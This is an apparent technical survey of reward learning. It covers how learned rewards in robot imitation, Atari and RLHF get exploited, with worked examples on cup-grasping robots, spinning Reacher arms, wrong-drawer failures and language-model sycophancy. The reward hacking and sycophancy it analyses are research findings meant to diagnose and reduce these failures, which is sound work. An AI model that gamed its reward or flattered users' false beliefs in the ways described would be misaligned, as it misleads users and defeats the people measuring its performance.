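The second term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. A reward of −5 for success and −6 for failure therefore works as well as 1 and 0. A *flat* reward gives different behaviours the same score, and rescaling can't separate them. A nearly flat reward still favours the right policy if its small differences rank behaviours correctly, but an algorithm that magnifies those differences also magnifies the noise in them.

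A true reward can also be zero almost everywhere. In the cup example, 94% of the initial policy's rollouts deserve no reward. Such a *sparse* reward makes learning slow because the robot has to succeed by chance before it learns anything, but a success receives the full reward. With a collapsed discriminator, the robot may succeed and still receive almost no reward, so exploring more doesn't help. Scoring some rollouts that a person has confirmed as successes would distinguish the two cases.

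A discriminator that hasn't collapsed can be more useful than a sparse true reward. In Żołna and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, an agent with the true reward and access to the demonstrations solved only one of four tasks, while TRAIL reached expert level on all four. The discriminator rewarded partial progress towards success, which the true reward did not.

### Rewards that fit only the demonstrations

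Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, argued that a widely used training objective makes rewards overfit to the demonstrations. Their target was *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumes that the expert produces a trajectory τ with probability exp(R(τ))/Z, where Z is the total of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Fitting the reward means maximising the average of

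R(demonstration) − log Z

Raising the reward of a demonstration improves the fit, while raising the reward of any other trajectory increases Z and makes the fit worse. Training therefore lowers the reward of all other trajectories, as far as the network can separate them from the demonstrations. Adversarial methods such as AIRL estimate Z from the agent's rollouts. AIRL builds its reward R into the discriminator D = exp(R)/(exp(R) + π), where π is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the action.

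BC-IRL instead judges a reward by the policy it produces. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent acts, the current reward scores the states it visits, and one reinforcement-learning update changes the policy.
2. At states taken from the demonstrations, the algorithm compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's. The loss is the average of (policy's action − expert's action)².
3. The chain rule gives the effect of a small change in the reward on the updated policy, and through it on the loss. The algorithm changes the reward in the direction that lowers the loss.

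This rule does not directly lower the reward of undemonstrated behaviour. The reward also has to guide learning from whatever states the agent explores, which favours rewards that are informative there. But the loss compares actions only at demonstrated states, so whether the reward is right elsewhere has to be tested experimentally.

In the first experiment, an agent moved across a plane towards a goal at the centre, with four demonstrations starting from the corners. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward, high along the four demonstrated paths and low elsewhere. BC-IRL learned a roughly bowl-shaped reward that improved steadily towards the goal. Szot and colleagues then froze each reward and trained new policies on it for five million steps, from the original starting region and from one that didn't overlap with it. The table gives the final squared distance to the goal, averaged over three runs.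 GCL and f-IRL are two more maximum-entropy methods, and "exact" means that the researchers computed Z instead of estimating it.

| Reward learned by | Original starts | New starts |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Exact maximum entropy | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GCL | 2.07 | 1.60 |

f-IRL fits the claim best, since its reward worked from the old starts and failed from the new ones. AIRL's average has a standard error of 0.78, larger than the average itself, so its runs must have differed widely. The exact method did about equally well in both regions, which isn't what overfitting to the demonstrations would predict. When the researchers put an obstacle in the way, the exact method reached 0.83 from new starts and BC-IRL 0.79, which is practically a tie. Some of the blame may therefore belong to the approximations in adversarial methods and not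 to the maximum-entropy objective.

A second experiment, with clearer results, used a simulated robot arm that had to move its hand to within 10 centimetres of a target. All 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides. *BC-IRL* reports how often new policies succeeded when the targets came from larger cubes. For comparison, the last column shows a policy from ordinary adversarial imitation (GAIL), reused without further training.

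| Side of target cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | GAIL policy, reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 88% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 58% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 37% |

AIRL's reward still worked in the 40-centimetre cube, which has eight times the volume of the demonstrated one. In a 55-centimetre cube, a robot that could reach only the demonstrated cube would succeed at most 16% of the time, even with the 10-centimetre tolerance. AIRL's reward was therefore somewhat informative well beyond the demonstrations. In the largest cube, however, training a new policy on that reward was no better than reusing an old one.

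More demonstrations made little difference. AIRL's success rate in the largest cube was 42% with five demonstrations and 38% with 100 (the main comparison gives 34% for 100). BC-IRL's was 69% with five and 76% with 100. All the demonstrations came from the same small cube, so adding more barely extended coverage.

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, later found that a learned reward can fail even in the environment where it was learned. They took rewards from standard adversarial training with 100 demonstrations of simulated walking and hopping, and trained new policies on them. The four-legged "ant" ended with a negative true return, and the other bodies stopped improving well below the expert's performance. AIRL's reward had passed this test in the arm experiment, with 96% success on the original targets, so the severity of the failure seems to depend on the task or the method.

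Older inverse reinforcement learning methods train a policy to completion after each change to the reward, which checks that the reward can train a policy. Modern methods alternate between small updates to the reward and the policy. By the end of training, the agent rarely makes beginners' mistakes, so the discriminator's recent data contain few of them. The two "undefined" entries in the cup example arise this way. A new policy, however, starts by making those mistakes. Sapora and colleagues kept all past rollouts in the training data, averaged five discriminators and occasionally restarted the policy during reward learning. The resulting rewards trained new policies much better.

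*TW-CRL* (2025), which proposes another reward-learning method, reports similar evidence from mazes. It provided demonstrations with the goal in a single cell, then let the goal appear anywhere. GAIL's average return fell from 159 to 55, while TW-CRL's fell from 253 to 221. A varying goal may make the maze harder even under a perfect reward, so GAIL's fall may overstate the fault in its reward. But TW-CRL's much smaller fall suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain GAIL's.

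### Is low reward a safe default?

Giving a low score to behaviour that the demonstrations don't cover can seem like sensible caution, because it keeps the agent close to what the expert did. On this view, losing some flexibility is better than risking over-estimating the reward.

In the four-corner experiment, AIRL's agent found the goal from the new starting region after 15 million steps, three times the original training budget, and its squared distance fell to 0.08. The reward was still high at the end of the demonstrated paths, and the region of flat reward around them delayed the agent without misdirecting it.

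That agent could still reach the demonstrated paths, but the robot can't use the handle grip if the cup's handle faces the wall. Gripping the right cup by the rim and picking up the wrong cup both score about zero, so the reward gives the robot no reason to prefer the right cup, or to do nothing rather than knock both cups off the table. A flat reward is not cautious, because a cautious reward would have to score harmful behaviour below harmless behaviour.

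The argument also assumes that every episode has the same length. When the agent can affect the length, even a correct reward of zero for undemonstrated behaviour can mislead it. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three states, which for the cup robot could be "on the table", "in the gripper" and "on the shelf". The expert lifts the cup and shelves it, which ends the episode. The robot lifts it, puts it back, lifts it again and then shelves it.

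Half of the expert's actions are lifts and half are shelvings. For the robot, the shares are one half for lifting, one quarter for putting back and one quarter for shelving. The ideal discriminator therefore gives D = 0.5 for lifting, 2/3 for shelving and 0 for putting the cup back. With the reward −log(1 − D), these are worth 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's return is

0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

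and the robot's is

0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The robot earns more by taking the detour because it collects the reward for lifting twice, and the zero for putting the cup back reduces its total by almost nothing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* points out that a perfect judge of actions doesn't solve this. Suppose an oracle gives R for the expert's action in each state and zero for anything else. Shelving the cup directly earns 1.99R, while lifting it and putting it back forever earns about 50R.

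Using log D reverses the problem. Every step now brings a penalty, which is large when D is near zero, and the penalties stop when the episode ends. If each step is penalised by 5 and the robot needs ten more to shelve the cup, it can avoid a total penalty of about 50 by pushing the cup off the table, provided that this ends the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues describe similar behaviour early in AIRL training, when the discriminator easily recognises the untrained agent, most rewards are negative, and agents often finish episodes early instead of imitating the expert. To correct this, they learn a reward for the state after an episode ends instead of fixing it at zero, so that ending an episode in a way the expert wouldn't can also be penalised.

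Good results can be misleading in tasks where the goal is to stay upright for as long as possible. Any strictly positive reward encourages the agent to keep the episode going, so it may perform well even if the discriminator has learned very little.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee a low score for everything unfamiliar. It lowers D on behaviour the agent has produced and, through generalisation, on behaviour the network treats as similar. A state that appears in neither the demonstrations nor the rollouts has no label. Sapora and colleagues average several discriminators partly because a single one might give such a state an unusually high value.

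## How wrong behaviour scores high and becomes common

An adversarial discriminator learns from the robot's own mistakes, but many reward models don't receive these negative examples. A success classifier may train only once, on a fixed set of pictures, and a model trained on ratings or comparisons may stop receiving new feedback while the policy is still changing. Either kind of model can give a high score to any mistake that looks like success.

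Suppose a classifier receives five yes-or-no features of each rollout: whether a cup ended up on the shelf, whether the gripper held a handle, whether the arm followed the demonstrated path, whether the gripper opened above the shelf, and whether the cup it held was red. The training set contains typical successes, where all five features are 1, and rollouts that achieved nothing, where all five are 0. Because the five features have the same value as each other in every training example, gradient descent that starts from zero gives them equal weights. If the raw output is 4 for a typical success and −4 for a rollout that achieved nothing, the five features together add 8, so each adds 1.6.

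| Outcome | Features present | Raw output | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual success | 5 | 4.0 | 98% |
| Wrong cup | 4 | 2.4 | 92% |
| Unusual success | 3 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Nothing achieved | 0 | −4.0 | 2% |

This classifier makes no mistakes on its training set, but it scores rollouts with the wrong cup above those with a rim grip. A rim grip differs from a usual success because it doesn't use the handle and follows a different path, while the wrong cup differs only in colour. Nothing in the training data makes the classifier weight colour more heavily than other features. Adding a few wrong-cup rollouts labelled "failure" would change that.

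The arm's path is a *spurious feature*. It goes along with success in the training data, but the true reward doesn't depend on it.

### Rewards that depend on the wrong features

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied rewards learned from comparisons in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot spoon-feeds a person or scratches an itch on their arm.

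Unlike the classifier above, these reward models were trained on plenty of bad behaviour. For each task, the researchers took an expert policy and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones, which gave 324 trajectories ranging from skilled to useless. They used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They then trained a neural network on these comparisons to predict reward, and trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps. The table shows this policy's results, with those of a policy trained on the true reward in brackets.

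| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 (3.4) | −42.7 (−5.6) | 10% (83%) |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 (124.0) | −27.4 (128.9) | 60% (99%) |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 (10.3) | −47.2 (248.4) | 1% (97%) |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward had the higher learned return but a far lower true return. So reinforcement learning had optimised the learned reward well, and the fault was in the reward itself. Tien and colleagues call this combination of low test error and bad behaviour after optimisation *reward misidentification*.

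In almost every training trajectory, the feeding robot's spoon approached the mouth from the front. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward relied on the signed difference in position. This difference is +10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and −10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres behind it. As long as the spoon stays in front, reducing the difference also reduces the distance. But the learned reward kept rising as the difference fell below 0, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the head.

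In Reacher, the reward model had learned a small positive weight on angular velocity, because fast movement and high reward were slightly correlated in the training data. This weight did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the arm could spin much faster than it had in the training data, and at those speeds the weight produced a large reward. The trained arm folded up and spun instead of reaching for the target.

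Tien and colleagues then tried removing distractors, which are inputs, such as joint velocities, that don't affect the true reward. This greatly improved performance in Reacher, where the arm did worse the more distractors they left in. It didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward does use.

Noisy labels also made the policies worse, though the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy. One simulated person chose between trajectories at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. EPIC measures the distance between reward functions, ignoring differences such as potential shaping. In the feeding task, the reward learned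 from these noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels when measured on the reward model's training data (0.136 compared with 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour that policies produced during optimisation (0.164 compared with 0.130).

Hiding relevant information had the largest effect. When the reward model for feeding couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. A policy that also couldn't observe the food, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time, so the hidden information was essential for learning the reward but not for doing the task. With full information, the learned reward produced 97% success in this comparison, well above the 60% in the main experiment. The severity of the failure therefore also depends on details of the training setup.

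More comparisons helped in some tasks. Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326, but success at itch scratching stayed near zero. Itch scratching improved sharply only when the researchers gave the reward model an extra input directly indicating whether the robot had scratched the itch. As one would expect, a simple true reward is easier to recover. In HalfCheetah, a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward was clearly misidentified only with the smallest dataset.

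Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks with deliberate spurious features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. If the training rollouts all go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success as well as reaching the goal does. But an agent can make the water still by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal usually has a particular position or colour during training but not during testing.

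IMPEC, Chen and colleagues' remedy, selects rollouts for a person to rank by estimating how much each one's rank would reduce the reward model's uncertainty. Each ranked rollout goes into a single ordered list, so one placement implies comparisons with all the others. In a task where the agent must cross a row of lava, the average return over five runs rose from 8.7 with standard preference learning to 17.7 with IMPEC, and the standard deviation fell from 12.8 to 2.0. Standard training found either the right reward or the spurious one, depending on the run's random seed. IMPEC had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as "not particularly strong", and no method did well at the task of going to a particular door.

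### What counts as reward hacking

If a reward model gives picking up the wrong cup a score of 0.7, the score is wrong even if nobody trains a policy on it. The error does no harm if the robot never picks up the wrong cup. It leads to reward hacking only when optimisation raises the learned reward by making the robot pick up that cup.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives one formal definition, which calls two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a person wants three rooms cleaned and values each equally. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the person would prefer the other two. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom creates no such reversal when the robot simply chooses which rooms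 to clean.

Such safe simplifications are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may randomise its actions in any way, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Nearly every learned reward is hackable by this standard. The standard covers only whether hacking is possible, so it does not predict what a particular training run will do.

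*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking for a reward that looks reasonable, meaning that it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions of a base policy. Such a reward is hacked when optimising it brings the true return below the base policy's. Requiring correlation excludes rewards nobody would choose, such as the true reward with its sign flipped, but still permits very large errors on behaviour that the base policy rarely produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

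The two definitions differ on a robot that shelves both the right cup and the wrong cup more often after training. Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't count this as hacking, because the robot's true return has risen. Under the definition used here it is hacking, because part of the gain in learned reward comes from shelving the wrong cup. This definition is more useful when a particular mistake matters even if the true return rises, for example because the wrong cup contains something dangerous.

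A policy can also learn to pursue the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Chen and colleagues describe a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin is always at the right-hand end during training. The agent can learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin, and it then misses a coin that lies elsewhere. Similarly, if the red cup always stood on the left during training, the cup robot might learn to take the left-hand cup, even with a perfect reward.

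An engineer can tell this apart from reward hacking by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward used in training. The perfect reward gives 0 to the wrong cup on the left, so the error is in the policy. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the error was in the learned reward, which gave the spinning arm a higher return than an arm that reached the target.

### How optimisation changes the frequencies

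Engineers often limit how far a policy can move from its starting point. *KL-regularised optimisation* maximises

average of r(x) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x) is the learned reward of a rollout x, and π₀(x) and π(x) are the probabilities that the initial policy and the new policy produce it. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) under the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence, so a small β means strong optimisation.

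If the new policy can assign any probabilities to the rollouts, this problem has an exact solution. Define

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all rollouts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*. So the optimal policy is π\*, or in short

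π(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Optimisation multiplies the initial probability of each rollout by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The formula doesn't contain the true reward.

When β is large, exp(r(x)/β) is close to 1 + r(x)/β, and Z is close to 1 + r̄/β, where r̄ is the initial policy's average reward. The new probability is therefore approximately

π₀(x) × (1 + (r(x) − r̄)/β)

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent if its reward is above average and less frequent if it is below. When many different rollouts lead to the same outcome, its reward is the average of theirs. A mistake can therefore spread even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores higher than most of what the robot currently does. This is a low bar for an untrained robot, which mostly fails.

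In the cup example, suppose the learned reward is 0.9 for a usual success, 0.1 for an unusual success, 0.7 for the wrong cup and 0.05 for achieving nothing. These rewards look good by ordinary standards, because they have a correlation of 0.74 with the true reward over the initial policy's rollouts and rank the usual success first. The calculation at β = 0.2 is as follows.

| Outcome | Learned reward r | Initial share | exp(r/β) | Product | New share |
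|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual success | 0.9 | 5% | 90.0 | 4.50 | 64.3% |
| Unusual success | 0.1 | 1% | 1.65 | 0.016 | 0.2% |
| Wrong cup | 0.7 | 4% | 33.1 | 1.32 | 18.9% |
| Nothing achieved | 0.05 | 90% | 1.28 | 1.16 | 16.5% |

Dividing each product by their total, 7.00, gives the new shares. The two kinds of success together rise from 6% to about 65%, so by that measure the training seems to have worked, but the robot also shelves the wrong cup almost five times as often as before, and the rim grip has nearly vanished. The reward for the wrong cup is far above the initial average of 0.119, while the reward for the rim grip, 0.1, is just below it.

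Stronger optimisation would eventually help here, because the reward model scores the usual success above the wrong cup. The wrong cup's share peaks at about 19% and then falls to 1.4% at β = 0.05. But if the wrong cup scored 0.95 instead of 0.7, stronger optimisation would eventually hurt. The learned reward would rise throughout, while the success rate would rise from 6% to a peak of about 46% and then fall to 32% at β = 0.05, where the wrong cup would account for 69% of rollouts.

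*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots that open drawers and stack cubes, refines the rule for weak optimisation. The relevant average is the average reward of the rollouts that an outcome *competes with*, meaning those it can replace. If the robot always shelves one of the two cups by its handle and training changes only which one, shelving the wrong cup competes with the usual success. Its reward of 0.7 is then below average, so it becomes rarer. If shelving the wrong cup can instead replace a rollout that achieves nothing, the same reward makes it more common.

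Which behaviour becomes common can change from scene to scene. Suppose the handle of the red cup faces the wall, so the robot achieves nothing when it tries the usual grip. The initial shares are then 1% for the rim grip, 4% for the wrong cup and 95% for achieving nothing. With the same rewards and β = 0.2, the wrong cup rises to 52%, and success falls from 1% to 0.6%. In this scene the robot is also hacking the reward by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The under-estimated reward for the rim grip and the over-estimated reward for the wrong cup make each other worse, because the correct way of doing the job no longer keeps the mistake from becoming common.

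Real training only approximates the formula. A network can't assign arbitrary probabilities to rollouts, and changing its behaviour in one situation often changes it in others. Fine-tuning can also create behaviour that the initial policy never showed, whereas in the formula an outcome that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

The penalty may also be an estimate that training can exploit. Tien and colleagues subtracted from the reward an estimate of the KL divergence between the agent's behaviour and the reward model's training data. They computed the estimate with a discriminator trained beforehand and left unchanged. Performance got worse, apparently because the agent found behaviour that scored well on both the reward model and the discriminator but still failed the task.

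### Why a low background gives no protection

A reward of exactly zero everywhere is safe from hacking, but only because every rollout then has the same exponential factor and the policy doesn't change. A reward model that gives almost no reward to anything outside its demonstrations can still be hacked if it gives too much reward to even one behaviour outside them. The table shows the result for four learned rewards at β = 0.2, in the ordinary scene where the robot can reach the handle.

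| Usual success | Unusual success | Wrong cup | Nothing achieved | Success after training | Wrong cup after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 64.6% | 18.9% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 67.0% | 19.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 2.6% | 58.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0% | 4.0% |

Lowering the background from 0.05 or 0.1 to zero, as in the second row, makes the wrong cup slightly more common. In the third row, the reward for the usual success has also collapsed, which can happen when a discriminator overfits. The wrong cup is then the only outcome with a reward, and it accounts for more than half of all rollouts. The size of the mistake is the same in the first three rows, and only the rewards for other outcomes differ.

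A reward model can be right about 99.9% of failures and still be more likely than not to contain an exploitable mistake. Suppose there are 1,000 distinct ways of failing, and the model wrongly gives each a high score with probability 0.1%, independently of the others. The chance that it makes at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The KL penalty does offer some protection against very rare mistakes. With every other reward at zero, an outcome with initial share p needs a reward of

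β log((1 − p)/p)

to reach half of all rollouts. At β = 0.2 this is 0.64 for the wrong cup, with its initial share of 4%. For a behaviour that the initial policy produces once in 10,000 rollouts, it is 1.84. A classifier whose output can't exceed 1 never gives that much. However, the common adversarial reward −log(1 − D) exceeds 1.84 as soon as D passes 0.84, and reducing β to 0.05 lowers the requirement to 0.46. The protection depends on having a bounded reward and on stopping the optimisation early enough.

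Continuing to train the discriminator also helps, because its score for the wrong cup falls once the robot shelves that cup often, whereas a frozen reward model's score stays the same.

### Frozen reward models in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) compared frozen reward models with ones that kept learning. They gave agents between three and nine demonstration episodes for each of nine video games. Each agent first imitated the demonstrations, then trained on a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between short clips, added gradually during training. In most experiments the researchers used the game's own score to choose the better clip, so they could measure the reward model's errors against the true reward.

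Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from each game's most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although a finished reward model should make the task easier to learn, this did not give significantly better results than training agent and reward model together in any game. It did much worse in three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learned reward rose while the game score collapsed. The agents had found loopholes, some of which the researchers trace to timing. The reward models matched the score well over long stretches of play but less precisely over short ones, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment.

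The same reward models had worked during the original runs. When an agent trains alongside its reward model, the comparisons cover the behaviour that agent goes through as it learns. A new agent can reach states that the comparisons never covered. When feedback continued during training, an exploit that became common soon appeared in the clips for comparison and lost its high score. Ibarz and colleagues still saw the true score drop temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but they found persistent hacking only with frozen models.

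Fresh feedback worked in Atari, but it doesn't always solve the problem. Tien and colleagues also tried it. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten new trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the older data, and updated the reward. The reward models remained accurate on test data, but the policies remained poor. Ten trajectories per round may have been too few, or the network may have been unable to represent the right reward from its inputs.

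Some loopholes came from the human feedback. In Pong and Breakout, annotators favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, even though only points count. The agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. These reward models had learned what the annotators rewarded, so more comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced the error.

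### Sycophancy in language models

Language models trained on human feedback show a similar problem. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with a user's belief when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exponential formula to work out when training makes it more common. (They write β for what is 1/β here.) Suppose the initial model agrees with a particular false belief with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers and m₀ the average over its other answers. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

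p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

For the wrong cup, the same formula gives 0.04 × 0.96 × (33.1 − 5.9)/7.0 = 0.149, the increase from 4% to 18.9%. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the initial model almost always agrees or almost never does, so agreement increases little when the model is confident of the facts.

Only the average rewards of the two kinds of answer matter under weak optimisation, but under strong optimisation a few answers with very high scores can determine which kind becomes more common. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0.3 and the other 1% score 2. Agreement has the lower average, 0.317, and becomes less common at β = 1. At β = 0.2, however, m₁ is about 225 and m₀ about 12, so agreement becomes much more common. A test of average scores would miss this increase, which comes almost entirely from the 1% of agreeing answers that score 2.

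Shapira and colleagues trace the reward for agreement to the comparisons. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model fits them perfectly, agreeing answers have the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of a person preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive on average. Winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee this. For example, if people prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but to a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time, the agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons. Its average log-odds, however, are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so the corrections have the higher average reward.

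To measure how often real reward models score agreement above correction, they took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher for most of them.

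Next they tested whether this difference predicts the effect of optimisation, using *best-of-N* selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. This works much like KL-regularised training. If a share U of the initial model's answers score no higher than a given answer, selection multiplies that answer's probability by about N × Uᴺ⁻¹. With N = 10, the factor is close to 10 for the highest-scoring answers and about 0.02 for a median one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on prompts where correction had scored higher.

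The prediction held, and the test was fair because the researchers had measured the reward difference on answers from another model. But best-of-N selection only chooses among existing answers and doesn't change the model. For reinforcement learning, the evidence is that a model trained on human feedback was more sycophantic than its counterpart without that training. This agrees with the theory, but it can't show that the reward difference caused the increase in sycophancy.

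Scarce data can't fully explain sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues' theory assumes unlimited comparisons, and the bias remains because people do prefer some answers that agree with the user. This counts against *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025), a position paper without experiments, which claims that reward hacking is fundamentally a failure to generalise to rare inputs. That claim fits the feeding robot, whose reward was wrong in a region the training data hardly covered, but not an error that annotators introduced in the common cases.

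The formula also gives the smallest correction that keeps a mistake from becoming more common, whatever caused the wrong score. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty of β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of the unwanted behaviour whenever that penalty is positive. For the wrong cup at β = 0.2, the penalty is 0.34, which keeps the wrong cup at 4% and raises success to 76% instead of 65%. But the penalty requires a detector for when the robot picks up the wrong cup, so someone must already have identified the mistake. If the detector is also a learned model, training may lead the robot to pick up wrong cups that the detector misses.

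## How a reward model can pass its tests and still be exploited

A penalty on shelving the wrong cup helps only if engineers already know that the reward model scores the wrong cup too highly. They usually look for such faults in two ways. They score recorded rollouts to see whether the model separates successes from failures, and they train a policy on the reward to see whether the policy succeeds more often. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

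*Robometer* reports both kinds of check. The researchers first measured how well each model's final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts. On a scale from −1 to 1, Robometer scored 0.64 and a rival model, RoboReward-4B, scored 0.50. They then trained a real robot arm on each reward. On a one-stage task, training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85%. Training with RoboReward raised it from 20% to 55%, even though RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

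### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, a preprint, Luo and colleagues found the same fault in Robometer itself. They trained robots in a simulator, which recorded exactly what happened in each rollout. In the drawer task, the robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. It succeeds if it opens the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. In a *wrong-object failure*, it doesn't reach that distance but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. In the stacking task, the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block, near a decoy cube that is either blue or nearly the same red.

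The robots used diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a short sequence of movements. The main initial policy had learned only from demonstrations. Each run then trained it for 5,040 episodes of reinforcement learning on a frozen reward. Robometer estimates the probability of success from the instruction and eight frames of the rollout, and this estimate served as the reward. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, gives a score from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. For comparison, they also trained policies on true task completion, measured as the middle drawer's final opening as a share of the required 54 millimetres.

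The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 (6.8 to 13.6) | +10.9 (7.3 to 14.5) |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 (1.2 to 10.6) | +11.6 (8.0 to 15.4) |
| True completion | +13.9 (9.5 to 18.3) | +1.6 (−2.0 to 5.2) |

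Judged by the success column alone, all three rewards appear to work. But all five Robometer runs increased wrong-object failures. Getting better at pulling drawers doesn't by itself explain this increase, because the policies trained on true completion improved more at the task without pulling the wrong drawer more often. They also ended up about as far from the initial policy as the Robometer policies did, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference either. Three further runs for each reward gave the same results.

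Luo and colleagues repeated the Robometer training from another initial policy and compared each test episode's outcome before and after training. Over five runs, training turned 302 failures that didn't involve the wrong object into successes and another 189 into wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly turned rollouts that had achieved little into ones that acted on either the right drawer or the wrong one.

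The researchers then ran the policies on a real robot arm without further training, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after Robometer training, but only to 10.0% after training on true completion. The 14.2-point gap between these failure rates has a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0, so its direction is fairly certain but its size isn't. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. The interval for Robometer's gain is −2.5 to 15.9 points, so the evidence that success and wrong-object failures rise together comes mainly from the simulator.

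### How an average hides a class of failures

Robometer had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.850 on the initial policy's rollouts. When the only failures included were wrong-object failures, its AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

The overall figure is a weighted average. Let S be the successes, W the wrong-object failures and N all other failures, and let λ be the share of failures that belong to W. Then

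AUROC(S against all failures) = λ × AUROC(S against W) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(S against N)

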